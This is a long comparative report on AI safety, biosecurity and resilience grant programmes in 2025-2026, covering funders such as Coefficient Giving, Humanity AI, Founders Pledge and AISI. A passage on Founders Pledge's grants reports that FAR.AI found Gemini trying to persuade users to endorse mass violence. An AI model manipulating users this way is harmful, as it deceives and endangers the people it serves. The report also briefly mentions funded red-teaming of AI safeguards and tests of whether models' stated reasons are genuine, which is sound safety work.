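Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team expected to direct more than $100 million in grants over the whole of 2026. The open call, which closed on 11 May, had no stated budget of its own. Anyone could apply in 500 words or fewer. The team encouraged people to submit ideas they were unsure about because, Coefficient Giving said, those with exciting proposals are "often too slow to ask for funding".

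Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on biosecurity sets out four categories:

| Category | Aim | One suggested project |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission suppression | Reduce the number of germs people breathe in | A gel, like an air freshener, that disinfects a room |
| Technical safeguards and governance | Keep biological weapons out of reach of terrorists, states and AI agents | A team that regularly tries to get past AI companies' safeguards |
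| Policy and advocacy | Help governments prevent and prepare for a biological disaster | A campaign for laws on screening DNA orders |
| Field-building | Bring more people into the work | A university fellowship for computational biologists |

The second category covers both model-focused work, such as better filters inside chatbots, and system-focused work, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

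The team wanted tests of AI models to produce results credible enough to make somebody act. It suggested, for example, testing whether a model can help experts develop dangerous new pathogens. Earlier studies had looked at novices, but a model that gives them little help could still be very useful to a trained virologist.

The team gave lower priority to some other subjects, including ultraviolet lamps and genetic sequencing to detect new germs, and said proposals on these were much less likely to succeed. The OpenAI Foundation funded this kind of sequencing in its SecureBio grant, so a subject the team ranks lower may be a priority for another donor.

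Coefficient planned to answer all applicants by the end of June and then investigate the best proposals for one to two months. It has not listed any awards on the call's page, so it is unclear how much of the year's money went to the call's applicants. The page names some earlier grantees without amounts, including ProEquip, which works on stockpiles of respirators for critical workers, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops protective equipment and ways to disinfect air.

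### Why buy respirators before anyone knows the threat?

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme, argues in *The Four Pillars* for defences that work against any germ, which the OpenAI Foundation also wants. He thinks vaccines and drugs for a list of known threats work well against natural diseases, but that a determined attacker can pick a germ that is not on the list or alter one that is. The Soviet weapons programme, for example, engineered a strain of plague to resist more than 15 kinds of antibiotics.

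Most such lists would also have left out mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life. Snyder-Beattie fears they could infect people, animals and plants, and survive in soil and dust.

Any germ still has to enter the body, and air is the hardest route to protect because people can boil water and wash their hands but can't stop breathing. His plan therefore starts with respirators.

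Snyder-Beattie favours elastomeric respirators, reusable masks with a rubber-like seal and replaceable filters. They typically cost less than $50, last more than ten years in storage and let through less than 1% of particles. If an infected person and a colleague both wear one, the two masks together let through less than 1% of 1%, or one particle in 10,000.

Scientists can design a vaccine only after they have identified the germ, and until then somebody has to keep the power stations, waterworks and hospitals running. Studies he cites suggest that this would take between 12 and 45 million people in the United States. If these workers have respirators from the first day, which requires ordering them in advance, everyone else can stay at home while scientists work on a cure.

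He thinks a concerted effort could stockpile 30 million respirators for the United States by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. At $50 each they would cost $1.5 billion, so his budget depends on a much lower price. He notes that some overseas manufacturers already claim to make them for less than $5, though a funder would want to test those first.

The calculation also depends on fit. If each respirator lets through 10% of particles, 1% gets from one person to the other, a hundred times as much as in his example. The respirators must also filter the air people breathe out. RAND, a US research organisation, likewise recommends a stockpile for vital workers and specifies respirators that filter exhaled air.

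Snyder-Beattie assumes that people will wear the equipment properly if infection means certain death. That is plausible, but they are less likely to do so in a pandemic that kills one person in fifty.

Workers also need clean places to eat and sleep. Providing them is fairly simple if the germ spreads only between people, but mirror bacteria could contaminate the outdoors. Snyder-Beattie wants to know whether households could then turn insulation into air filters and use a furnace fan to push clean air through the house. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, said the plan had "crazy-sounding components", presumably including this one. A team could test the idea cheaply by converting a few houses and counting the particles inside.

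The other two parts of the plan are early detection and medical treatments. If infections double every three days, a germ that has reached 0.1% of the world's population could reach everyone about 30 days later. Snyder-Beattie therefore wants a warning at around that level and estimates that an initial detection system would cost less than $100 million a year.

### An open governance call that closed

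The AI governance call was for work on catastrophes that AI might cause soon, for example within 15 years. Coefficient listed six areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, rules for leading AI companies, international agreements, law, and research into how a catastrophe might come about. It excluded work without major relevance to a global catastrophe, so a study of fake evidence in family courts would have been out of scope.

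Coefficient usually wanted to give a new grantee $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then consider renewal after seeing some results. It preferred to leave smaller projects to other donors. The maximum British seed grant of £200,000 would have been near the bottom of this range.

An application could also reach more than 20 other philanthropists who had asked to hear about grants that Coefficient recommended. This is convenient for applicants, but several donors may rely on one team's judgement, so applicants rejected by Coefficient's staff may find it harder to get money elsewhere.

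Coefficient had hoped to keep the form open indefinitely, but closed it on 25 January 2026. It said staff would spend less time on this call and more time looking for important gaps. It also expected its total giving on AI governance to grow that year, so funding could increase while researchers had no open call to apply to. The change makes sense if nobody is applying to do the most important work, but, as with other invited grants, it may exclude researchers the staff don't know. Coefficient says it will probably open more governance calls, but has not said when.

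### How a change of priorities reached applicants

By 19 December 2025, Coefficient Giving had opened a competition for AI tools that improve forecasts and reasoning. It planned to award about $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on the subject describes two kinds of work. The first is AI that estimates the odds of events for which statistics are little help, such as a nuclear war. The second is AI that might break a vague question about a policy's "overall effect" into smaller ones that people can measure and check.

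The second kind concerned the reasoning of AI models that people use in law, research and government. In one suggested test, researchers ask a model to justify an answer, then change the factor it gave as the reason. If a model gives an applicant's low income as its reason for refusing a loan, researchers could raise the income and see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the stated reason was probably not the real one. Coefficient also wanted "fact-tracers", tools that follow a claim back through its sources to where it first appeared.

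The forecasting team had considered whether such projects might speed up AI development, for instance by producing useful training data. It judged that the benefits were likely to outweigh this risk, partly because the sums were small and the tools had narrow uses.

The deadline for proposals was 6 February 2026. On 25 February Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It said it would still assess the proposals but expected to fund fewer than planned. The fund closed on 30 March. Coefficient says it will continue to make key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

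The proposals had not changed in those 19 days. If Coefficient would have funded 20 projects and now has room for eight, the team ranked twelfth loses its grant, and a better budget could not have prevented that. The team may also have kept a researcher waiting for the money or delayed applying to another funder.

The damage was limited in some ways. The first submission was short. Coefficient had also promised an answer within six to eight weeks, so people who applied near the deadline heard about the change before a decision was due. Coefficient says it contacted every applicant. AISI, by contrast, has never publicly explained what happened to the second phase of its systemic grants.

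The closure also affects later applicants, because forecasting projects must now compete with other work in the remaining funds. A tool for predicting AI accidents fits well in a fund about transformative AI, but one for predicting famines would need funding from elsewhere. In its notices, Coefficient does not explain why it closed the fund or state how many proposals it funded.

### Humanity AI's ten members and $500 million

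Humanity AI started on 14 October 2025. Its founding members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. They promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

Each member agreed to make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. "Security" here includes driverless cars and automated loan decisions, so a study of bias in lending could qualify, although AISI had dropped bias from its scope when it added "Security" to its name.

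The five headings cover institutions and activities that AI is already changing, rather than catastrophe, and the issue in each is who controls the change. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes the coalition as an attempt to reduce developers' control over AI.

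Members distribute the money through their own grants and through a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. The launch announcement does not say how much will go into the pool. If the members split the pledge equally, each would give $10 million a year, a modest sum for the Ford Foundation, which has an endowment of $16 billion.

It is also hard to tell how much of the $500 million is new, because members could count projects they would have funded anyway.

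### The first pooled grants

On 12 May 2026 the members announced "more than $18 million" in pooled grants. Only $8 million of this had recipients, whom the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | $500,000 | Civil rights and liberties |
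| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $500,000 | Accountability and repair after digital and AI harms |
| Council on Foreign Relations | $500,000 | Policy analysis and public discussion |
| DAIR Institute | $500,000 | Research led by communities |
| Kinfolk Tech | $500,000 | Collective memory through art and technology |
| Partnership on AI | $500,000 | Joint research by academics, companies, charities and the media |
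| Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Training and contacts for journalists who cover AI |
| Student Defense | $500,000 | Guidance on AI for colleges, especially those short of money |
| TechEquity | $500,000 | Holding technology companies to account for economic harm |
| AI Civics, led by Data & Society | $3 million | Public meetings in libraries on how communities should use AI |

Some of these grants fit the idea of societal resilience well. For example, a college with a plan for AI in its courses is less likely to adopt a bad product in a hurry. Kinfolk Tech's work is less closely linked to resilience, though it may be valuable for other reasons. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) states the coalition's aim as ensuring that Americans can shape AI, which is broader than protecting them from it.

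The remaining $10 million was for the open call that began in September, which covers education, labour and the arts, but not democracy or security. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, so the money could fund between 10 and 133 projects. Recipients get the money upfront where feasible, which is much easier for a small charity than AISI's payment in arrears.

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) requires the people most affected to set the goals and drive the work. In such a project, teachers might agree on rules for AI in their schools, or workers might challenge an employer's use of AI surveillance. Projects that mainly produce research or mainly teach people to use AI tools are out of scope. An academic study of nurses' over-reliance on AI would therefore be ineligible unless nurses led it and intended to act on the results.

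Applications closed on 21 October 2026, and Humanity AI does not appear to have announced any winners yet. The pool had therefore awarded $8 million, or 1.6% of the $500 million, by late 2026. This figure excludes members' own grants, for which the coalition has not announced a total.

### Who should decide what matters?

Humanity AI's case rests on the claim that the communities most affected by AI should have the greatest say in its future, as Siegel Family Endowment argues in *Who Controls AI?*. Involving these communities also has practical benefits. A warehouse worker knows which safety warnings colleagues ignore, and staff are more likely to follow a rule they helped to write. The members also cite a Pew survey in which 55% of US adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. The survey supports the aim but does not show that these grants will give people any control.

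Someone mainly concerned with catastrophic risk could reply that the victims of a future pandemic cannot apply for a grant as a community. Unions and associations represent teachers and artists, but usually no organised group represents the people at risk from a danger that threatens everyone and has not yet hurt anyone. The coalition's first grants also do not fit its argument well. Most went to established organisations, including the Council on Foreign Relations, which is not a grassroots group. The open call is much closer to what the members say they want.

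Coefficient's approach works best for problems like stockpiling respirators. Voters rarely reward a government for storing equipment that nobody has needed, and no company can charge the public for preventing a pandemic. A donor can fund unpopular preparations, and a few hundred million dollars is a small sum if it keeps a country's water and electricity running.

But this gives a small staff, paid largely from one couple's fortune, a great deal of influence over which dangers get attention. Their estimates may be careful, but the people who bear the consequences have no say in them. A clerk who has just lost her job because of faulty software may reasonably ask why her problem ranks below an organism that does not exist. Coefficient can answer that other donors are better placed to help her, but that is only true if those donors come forward.

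Some foundations combine the two concerns. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a five-year, $100 million programme in July to protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services from AI-enabled attacks, reduce the risks from AI and biotechnology, and support rules for new technologies. It had announced $10 million in exploratory grants in February. Like Coefficient, Hewlett worries about security, but it stresses near-term problems and the safety of ordinary families.

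### Founders Pledge and government testing

In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, focused more narrowly on helping the public bodies that test or regulate advanced AI. It made five grants, worth $1,164,600 in total. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026) argues that these bodies are small and have to rely on outside expertise. The most urgent case was the EU's AI Office, which was due on 2 August to gain powers to enforce rules on the most capable models.

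Two grants paid for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000, with part of the money donated by members of Founders Pledge. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on these topics by more than 50 percentage points. This happened before the grant, so it is evidence of FAR.AI's ability rather than of the grant's effect.

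The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard of test results. A model's score on a test can depend on details that reports often omit, such as how many attempts the laboratory allowed. EvalEval's common format records these details, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has adopted it. If other testers also adopt it, the grant could be very good value, because regulators could compare results without paying to repeat the tests.

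These three grants are mainly about AI models, but they strengthen institutions outside the companies. The best argument for them is that a law achieves little if the regulator cannot tell whether a company has broken it. But relying on testers funded by private donors is risky, because the regulator could lose its evidence if the donors lose interest, as Coefficient did with its forecasting fund. Governments could avoid this by paying for the tests themselves, though perhaps not in time for an August deadline.

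Supporters of Humanity AI's approach could add that better tests do not give the public more say over AI. A council using a model that passed every manipulation test might still cut off benefits for the wrong people.

The other two grants were for coordination and advocacy. Future Matters, a non-profit in Berlin, received $301,600 to help about 130 organisations share information and respond together when a company releases a risky model. This should reduce duplicated work, although groups that agree on a single message may all make the same mistake.

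The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for opinion polls and media work in defence of the UK's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge believed that political support for AISI had weakened and that the government might dismantle the institutions earlier ministers had built. In October 2026 the government instead promised AISI another £120 million. The campaign may have helped, but no public evidence shows that the polls influenced the Treasury, and AISI may never have been in much danger.

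## Where the programmes agree and differ in what they fund

The table compares the main programmes. "C$" means Canadian dollars, and a dash marks missing information.

| Funder and programme | Instrument | Amount and status | Size of grant | Length | Who sets priorities | Who makes the final choice | Recipients named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, systemic grants | Open call | £8.5m pledge, up to £4m award | Up to £200,000 | 12 months | AISI, with applicants' ideas | AISI, after a panel | Yes |
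| AISI, Challenge Fund | Open call | £5m pledge | £50,000–£200,000 | – | AISI | AISI | No |
| CIFAR, Canada | Small grants and team awards | C$27m pledge, about C$4m award | C$100,000–C$700,000 | 1–2 years | Co-directors, with researchers' ideas | CIFAR | Yes |
| DARPA and ARPA-H | Prize | $29.5m pledge, $8.5m award in the final, $830,000 payment later | $1.5m–$4m in the final | 2 years | The two agencies | Contest score | Yes |
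| OpenAI Foundation, AI Resilience | Apparently invited | Over $130m pledge, $17.2m award | $17.2m (one known grant) | 1 year | Foundation | Foundation's board | One |
| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | Open call | $90.5m award in two rounds | Average $195,000, then $307,000 | – | Foundation | – | Yes |
| OpenAI, policy grants | Open call | $1m award, plus up to $1m in credits | Average $71,000 | 6 months | OpenAI | – | Yes |
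| OpenAI, Daybreak | In-kind support | $1bn pledge | – | About 6 months | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic, Economic Futures Research Fund | Grants to institutions | $200m pledge | Mostly $5m–$30m | – | Anthropic | – | – |
| AI Safety Fund | Invited, then competitive | Over $5m award in 2025 | $350,000–$600,000 in one call | Up to 1 year | – | – | Yes |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Open call and staff's own searches | Over $150m award in 2026 | – | – | Coefficient staff | Investigator and usually one colleague | Some |
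| Humanity AI, pooled fund | Direct grants, then open call | $500m pledge by members, $8m award | $75,000–$1m in the open call | Up to 3 years | Ten foundations | – | Yes |

Figures for money paid out are rare. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from a platform for public grant proposals, cites one for the OpenAI Foundation. Inside Philanthropy reported in September 2026 that the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation's one-year goal of $1 billion counts agreements, so it could reach the goal before paying out most of the money. The report doesn't show how much of the $200 million went to resilience.

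### Selection rates and unmet demand

AISI funded 20 of more than 300 applications for its systemic grants, or under 7%. The People-First AI Fund chose 208 of roughly 3,000 applicants in its first round, about 7%. OpenAI chose 14 policy projects after more than 400 people and organisations responded, which is under 4% if every response was an application.

These rates show that many people wanted the money, but not how many good projects went unfunded. Some rejected proposals were probably weak or out of scope, and others may have found money elsewhere. The People-First figure is especially weak evidence about resilience research, because the fund offered unrestricted cash to community groups, most of which would welcome it regardless of AI.

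A smaller competition gives better evidence of unmet demand. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, finished distributing $1 million among 33 of 581 applications, or just under 6%. Its reviewers screened out 143 applications and endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding them at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost another $1.8 million or so. This estimate is reasonable, although it depends on the reviewers' standards and covers AI safety in general.

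AISI's closest equivalent is the 62 shortlisted applications that it did not fund. Giving each the maximum grant would have cost £12.4 million, about three times the budget for the winners. But reviewers shortlisted these applications for a closer look, and AISI has not published how many the panel thought deserved funding.

A success rate also depends on which applications are counted. AISI's 20 winners were 24% of its shortlist. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which finances work on threats to humanity's future, says more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one of its fast "speculation grants". Applicants need one to be guaranteed a place in a round, so the high rate mostly reflects earlier selection.

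More money would not always help applicants, either. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says its growth is limited mainly by staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from its AI staff, claims that donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but have too few advisers to find and check projects. A recruiter has a reason to stress the shortage, but AISI and Coefficient do seem to face different limits. AISI had 82 shortlisted proposals and money for 20, so another £2 million would have paid for ten more, whereas Coefficient would first need someone to investigate the extra ten.

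### Present harms or future catastrophes

Humanity AI and Coefficient Giving are furthest apart on this choice. Siegel Family Endowment, a member of Humanity AI, objects to the story that AI is inevitable, transformative and too complex for ordinary people to shape. It wants to give more influence to people already affected by AI. Coefficient's head of AI safety and biosecurity grants thinks that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years and that the world is not ready for it.

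Someone can hold both views, expecting AI to transform society soon and wanting teachers and nurses to have a say in how. In practice, the funders disagree largely about how fast to spend. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations benefit more from money today than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. In August 2026, it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Humanity AI spread its pledge over five years and asks communities to set each project's goals, which takes longer.

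If extremely capable AI arrives in 2028, a three-year community project that starts in 2027 will still be under way, and its rules for last year's classroom software may be out of date. If it arrives in 2045, those rules will have been useful to teachers for many years, while some of Coefficient's largest grants may look rushed. Coefficient says most of its work would be worth doing even on the slower timetable. Much of Humanity AI's work would also help in either case, since a college that already has a process for making decisions about AI can use it again when the technology changes.

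The other programmes are harder to classify by whether they focus on current or future risks. UK AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* invited proposals on both ongoing and anticipated risks, and aimed to find measures that governments could fund before those risks caused severe harm. CIFAR's directors preferred known current and emerging risks. The OpenAI Foundation says it chose "large, near-term risks", but its list includes both engineered pandemics, which have not happened, and the effects of chatbots on young people, who already use them. The term "near-term" therefore does little to distinguish the programmes.

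### Defence against one threat or many

The OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient's biosecurity team both favour defences that work against any germ, since nobody knows which one an attacker would pick. The foundation's plan to prove software free of whole classes of flaws follows similar reasoning.

DARPA's competition and CIFAR's team on fake evidence addressed narrower problems. Brooks describes CIFAR's team awards as money to "design, develop and implement" solutions to particular challenges. Narrow problems are also easier to score, as DARPA's competition showed.

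AISI told applicants in its FAQ that it wanted to understand both risks across sectors and risks specific to one system. This makes sense for a first round, because a funder cannot know whether hospitals and courts need the same protection until somebody has studied both.

Even a broad defence against one kind of threat may not help against another. An air filter may stop many germs, but it won't work if an attack on the electricity grid turns it off. "All-hazards" projects prepare for a wider range of disasters. For example, a way to feed people when normal supplies stop would help whether the cause was a virus, a cyberattack or a volcano. These projects seem to be getting a smaller share of SFF's money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that the fund used to give them a larger share, but that in 2025 all work on global catastrophes other than AI and biological threats received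 only about $161,000 of $34 million.

That estimate is rough. Its author sorted 89 organisations by looking at their websites, and the plausible range is $30,000 to $292,000. Even the top of that range is less than 1% of the total. The trend is less certain because the author had not analysed earlier years as closely.

### Academic research or working services

AISI and CIFAR mostly funded universities, partly because they wanted to build a community of researchers. CIFAR's second set of small grants moved further from engineering than its first. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) reports eight projects in the second set that use the social sciences and humanities. Humanity AI's open call excludes proposals that mainly produce research, because the coalition wants affected people to act. Daybreak provides a service, and the SecureBio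 grant pays to run a service faster and on a larger scale.

The grant sizes reflect this choice. AISI's £200,000 maximum was worth about $268,000 at the exchange rate in its announcement of OpenAI's alignment donation. The SecureBio grant, which also lasts a year, was about 64 times larger. A few salaries can fund a study of how doctors use AI, but a detection service has to collect and process samples every week. Governments also pay more for some model-focused research. According to Manifund, the US government programme AI Forge offers universities about $1.5 million for one year of work on the control and reliability of AI systems. This is more than five times AISI's maximum, so researchers who can work on either models or institutions have a financial reason to choose models.

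Some projects fall between research and service. OpenAI gave one of its policy grants to the hospital of the University of São Paulo's medical school, which has a prototype that organises patients' records for Brazil's public health system. The hospital will test whether the prototype reduces scattered record-keeping and helps staff spot patients who need attention. It will use artificial or anonymised data, so a mistake cannot harm a patient. OpenAI lists the project under economic opportunity, although a British reviewer could easily have classed it as systemic safety. The test could save a public hospital from buying a product that does not work, but it will not show how tired doctors use it on a night shift.

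Funders need to support both research and services. Otherwise, hospitals may have no money to act on a good result, or a service may expand before anyone has tested it. CIFAR comes closest to a planned path from research to services, with small grants for exploration and larger ones for tools. AISI promised a similar path but has not opened its second phase.

### Open calls and invited grants

AISI chose an open call because it wanted ideas from groups it had "little awareness of". The People-First AI Fund and OpenAI's policy grants also used open calls. Humanity AI made its first awards directly and opened a competition later. As of 1 November 2026, the OpenAI Foundation still had no way to apply for funding for AI safety work.

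Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from funders that don't accept general applications. Manifund lists 13 AI safety funders and estimates that they will give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting. The six that accept general applications account for about $142 million of that, or 8%. Coefficient, which accounts for more than half the total, runs calls on particular subjects but usually finds grants through its own research.

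Speed is one reason. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. AISI's competition took more than four months to give out less money. Coefficient Giving's typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator.

The number of staff also affects whether a programme can run a call for applications. Manifund counts three publicly named people on the OpenAI Foundation's resilience team and estimates that the programme will give $250 million in 2026, about $83 million per team member. Those three people could not also read thousands of applications. The foundation could hire outside reviewers, as AISI did, but has chosen not to run a call.

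Invited grants tend to reach the same organisations. SecureBio has received money from Coefficient, the AI Safety Fund and the OpenAI Foundation. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page, published before the funder became Coefficient, also lists grants to the Council on Strategic Risks and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. OpenAI later gave the council a policy grant, and Founders Pledge supported the centre. This overlap makes it harder to dismiss the worry that invited grants favour groups the funders already know, though these may also be the best groups for the work.

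Some open calls limit applicants' choice of subject. OpenAI's policy call and UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund* notice tied proposals to the funder's priorities, whereas AISI's systemic call and CIFAR's programme gave researchers more choice.

### Risks that funders name but rarely fund

The programmes agree most on biosecurity and AI agents. Agents were the largest subject among AISI's systemic grants and appear in several AI Safety Fund projects. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and other funders offered up to $10 million for research on how agents interact, though Schmidt had not named any winners by 1 November 2026, Manifund reports.

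Several other risks appear in calls and strategies but in few grants:

- **Insurance for AI failures.** AISI asked for research on this but funded no project with a matching title. OpenAI's "livelihood insurance" grant concerns workers' incomes, not damage from faulty software.
- **Young people's use of chatbots.** The OpenAI Foundation and AISI's own staff both treat this as a priority, but the clearest grant money is the $5 million from OpenAI the company.
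- **Food, water and energy.** These are also missing from AISI's project titles. Utilities can apply for Daybreak, yet Vlădescu (2026), in *OpenAI, program de 1 miliard de dolari pentru apărarea infrastructurii critice*, reports OpenAI's own admission that AI cannot by itself solve the shortage of specialist staff or the difficulty of protecting physical equipment.
- **Fraud.** AISI's Societal Resilience team treats it as a priority, but no grant in the programmes compared here has fraud as its stated subject.

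Recovering from harm also gets less attention than preventing or detecting it. If a council's software wrongly stops people's benefits, for example, recovery means finding those people, paying them back and helping any who lost their homes in the meantime. Humanity AI's $500,000 for the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice is one of the few grants with repair as a stated purpose.

These gaps may have ordinary causes. Water companies rarely employ anyone who writes grant proposals, and insurers may see no reason to share their pricing research. Funders may also assume that governments are responsible for water and banks for fraud. An open call will not fill the gaps if the right people do not apply, so invited grants may suit insurance and water better than AI agents, which already attract plenty of researchers.

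### Is resilience a small share of AI safety funding?

Published figures suggest that Coefficient Giving and SFF both favour AI over biosecurity, though the comparison depends heavily on how the categories are defined. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field, and $65 million to biosecurity, or about 16% of the two together. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI at 86% of the year's recommendations and biosecurity at 7%.

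Neither count has a separate line for work on AI in institutions, markets and infrastructure. SFF's AI category could include both a study of how courts use chatbots and one of a model's inner workings. The figures show that biosecurity received much less than AI safety, but not how much of the AI money went to resilience in AISI's sense.

Manifund has also built a larger database, Trace, which covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003 and more than 4,500 grants, according to *Announcing Trace*. Users can sort the grants by cause, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some totals are guesses. Trace's main sources in August 2026 included AISI and the OpenAI Foundation, but not CIFAR, DARPA or Humanity AI. Leaving these out would probably make funding for resilience look smaller than it is.

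*A genealogy of AI safety* counts events in the field's history and classes about 60% of those from 2024–2026 as technical safety. This share measures activity rather than funding, since a $10,000 paper and a $10 million laboratory could each count as one event.

A rough calculation for 2026 shows how much the definition matters. It starts with the $1.85 billion in Manifund's list and adds programmes one group at a time:

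| What counts as resilience | Resilience | All funding counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI's first pooled grants | $8m | $1,860m | 0.4% |
| Also biosecurity | $175m | $2,010m | 9% |
| Also jobs and the economy | $376m | $2,211m | 17% |
| Also cyber defence | $1,376m | $3,211m | 43% |

The second row adds Coefficient's biosecurity grants and the SecureBio award, the third adds Anthropic's $200 million fund and the cash in OpenAI's policy grants, and the fourth adds Daybreak. The calculation mixes awards, pledges and credits, and Anthropic may spend its fund over several years, so none of the percentages is a good estimate of actual spending. The first row is probably too low, because Manifund's total must contain some resilience work that nobody has labelled as such.

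Most of the jump in the last row comes from taking OpenAI's $1 billion at face value. If Daybreak's credits were worth 15% of their list price to users, as in the earlier water utility example, the share would be 22% instead of 43%. Large gifts of computing raise the same problem. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing that it valued at $250 million for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund leaves this gift out of its table.

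Each definition has reasonable arguments for it. Respirators would protect people from both AI-designed and natural viruses, so a strict count might include only part of their cost. A retraining programme would count if it helped people who lost their jobs to AI, but it would be ordinary labour policy if they lost them because a factory moved abroad. The case for including cyber defence is the strongest because attackers already use AI, though much of the work would be necessary without it.

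Resilience probably receives a small share of the funding if the term covers only research on how hospitals, courts and schools can use AI safely. That claim is much weaker if the term also covers pandemic defence, cybersecurity and help for workers.

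## How the results have been assessed

AISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of its systemic safety grants by December 2026. The twelve-month projects were due to end in February 2026 on the official timetable, or in April if counted from the announcement of the winners. Officials may still be writing an evaluation, or may have finished one without publishing it.

An update to BABL AI's *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* claims that the government confirmed a second phase in July 2025 and that an AISI report that summer included findings from the first phase. No official announcement seems to support either claim. AISI's grants page mentioned no second phase nine months after the supposed confirmation, and teams that won their grants in April 2025 would have had few findings by that summer.

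### Official checks on the UK grants

UKRI, which ran the review for AISI, commissions evaluations of projects and programmes worth more than £20 million. According to the National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), it also evaluates smaller ones that are novel, contentious or politically important, or that could help it learn what works. AISI's first phase cost at most £4 million, and Computer Weekly reported £8.5 million for the whole scheme, both below the threshold. The programme might have qualified as novel, but AISI provided the money and made the final decisions, so it is unclear whether UKRI's rule covers it.

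UKRI monitors smaller research grants through Researchfish, an online system where researchers enter their papers and tools once a year, along with any products or policies that changed as a result. UKRI then publishes the entries. If AISI's grantees follow the same procedure, Researchfish would be a good place to look for a list of what they produced, though researchers write the entries themselves.

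The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, examined UKRI's grants as a whole in May 2025 and criticised the lack of measurable objectives for UKRI's spending. The Public Accounts Committee (2025) questioned UKRI's chief executive about the report in June. In late November 2026, the latest work on the National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* page included research infrastructure and the science department's accounts, but nothing on AISI or its grants. This is unsurprising because £4 million is less than 0.1% of the £6 billion UKRI spent on research and innovation grants in 2023–24.

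AISI should already have most of what it needs for a simple review, since 20 teams would have sent it about 80 quarterly updates and 20 final reports. AISI planned to agree detailed performance measures with each team at the start of its grant. Setting measures team by team makes sense for managing 20 very different projects, but it makes the results hard to combine.

AISI had planned to judge phase one by whether it identified good subjects for larger grants and whether the teams came to share an understanding of the field. There is no public answer to either question. AISI has not published a list of subjects. It could have tested for a shared understanding by asking the teams the same questions at the start and end of their grants, but if it did, it has not released the answers.

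### From outputs to effects on harm

A list of papers and tools is the weakest evidence that a programme worked, because people may never have read the papers or opened the tools. Evidence that a hospital or court used a result is better, and evidence that the result made people's work more accurate or a system harder to attack is better still. The strongest evidence would show that less harm occurred than would have without the grant.

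| Programme or grant | Main public evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, systemic grants | A report on AI in crises, discussed with officials and companies | Whether anyone adopted its advice |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | No list of projects | What the money paid for |
| CIFAR, courts project | Software and images for testing detectors | Whether courts can use the planned tool |
| DARPA and ARPA-H, AI Cyber Challenge | Scores in a controlled test, then repairs to real software | Whether the repairs prevented attacks |
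| AI Safety Fund | Tests of AI models that other people can use | Whether the results changed a company's decisions |
| OpenAI, Daybreak | OpenAI's own account of repairs at water utilities | How many utilities and repairs |
| OpenAI Foundation, SecureBio grant | A public target for faster results | Whether SecureBio meets it |

The AI Cyber Challenge has the best evidence in the table, because it combines a controlled test with repairs to software that people use. But neither proves that the competition prevented a break-in, since an attacker might never have found the repaired flaws.

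Many of the other programmes are too new to judge by their results. They include OpenAI's policy grants, the SecureBio grant, CIFAR's courts project, Humanity AI's pooled grants, Anthropic's research fund and the OpenAI Foundation's second round of community grants.

This excuse no longer applies to AISI's seed grants, the AI Safety Fund's first round, CIFAR's first ten small grants or any early grants from Anthropic. It is too soon to measure these programmes' full effect, but each funder could now report what every project produced, including those that failed, and who has used the results.

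### Why results are hard to show

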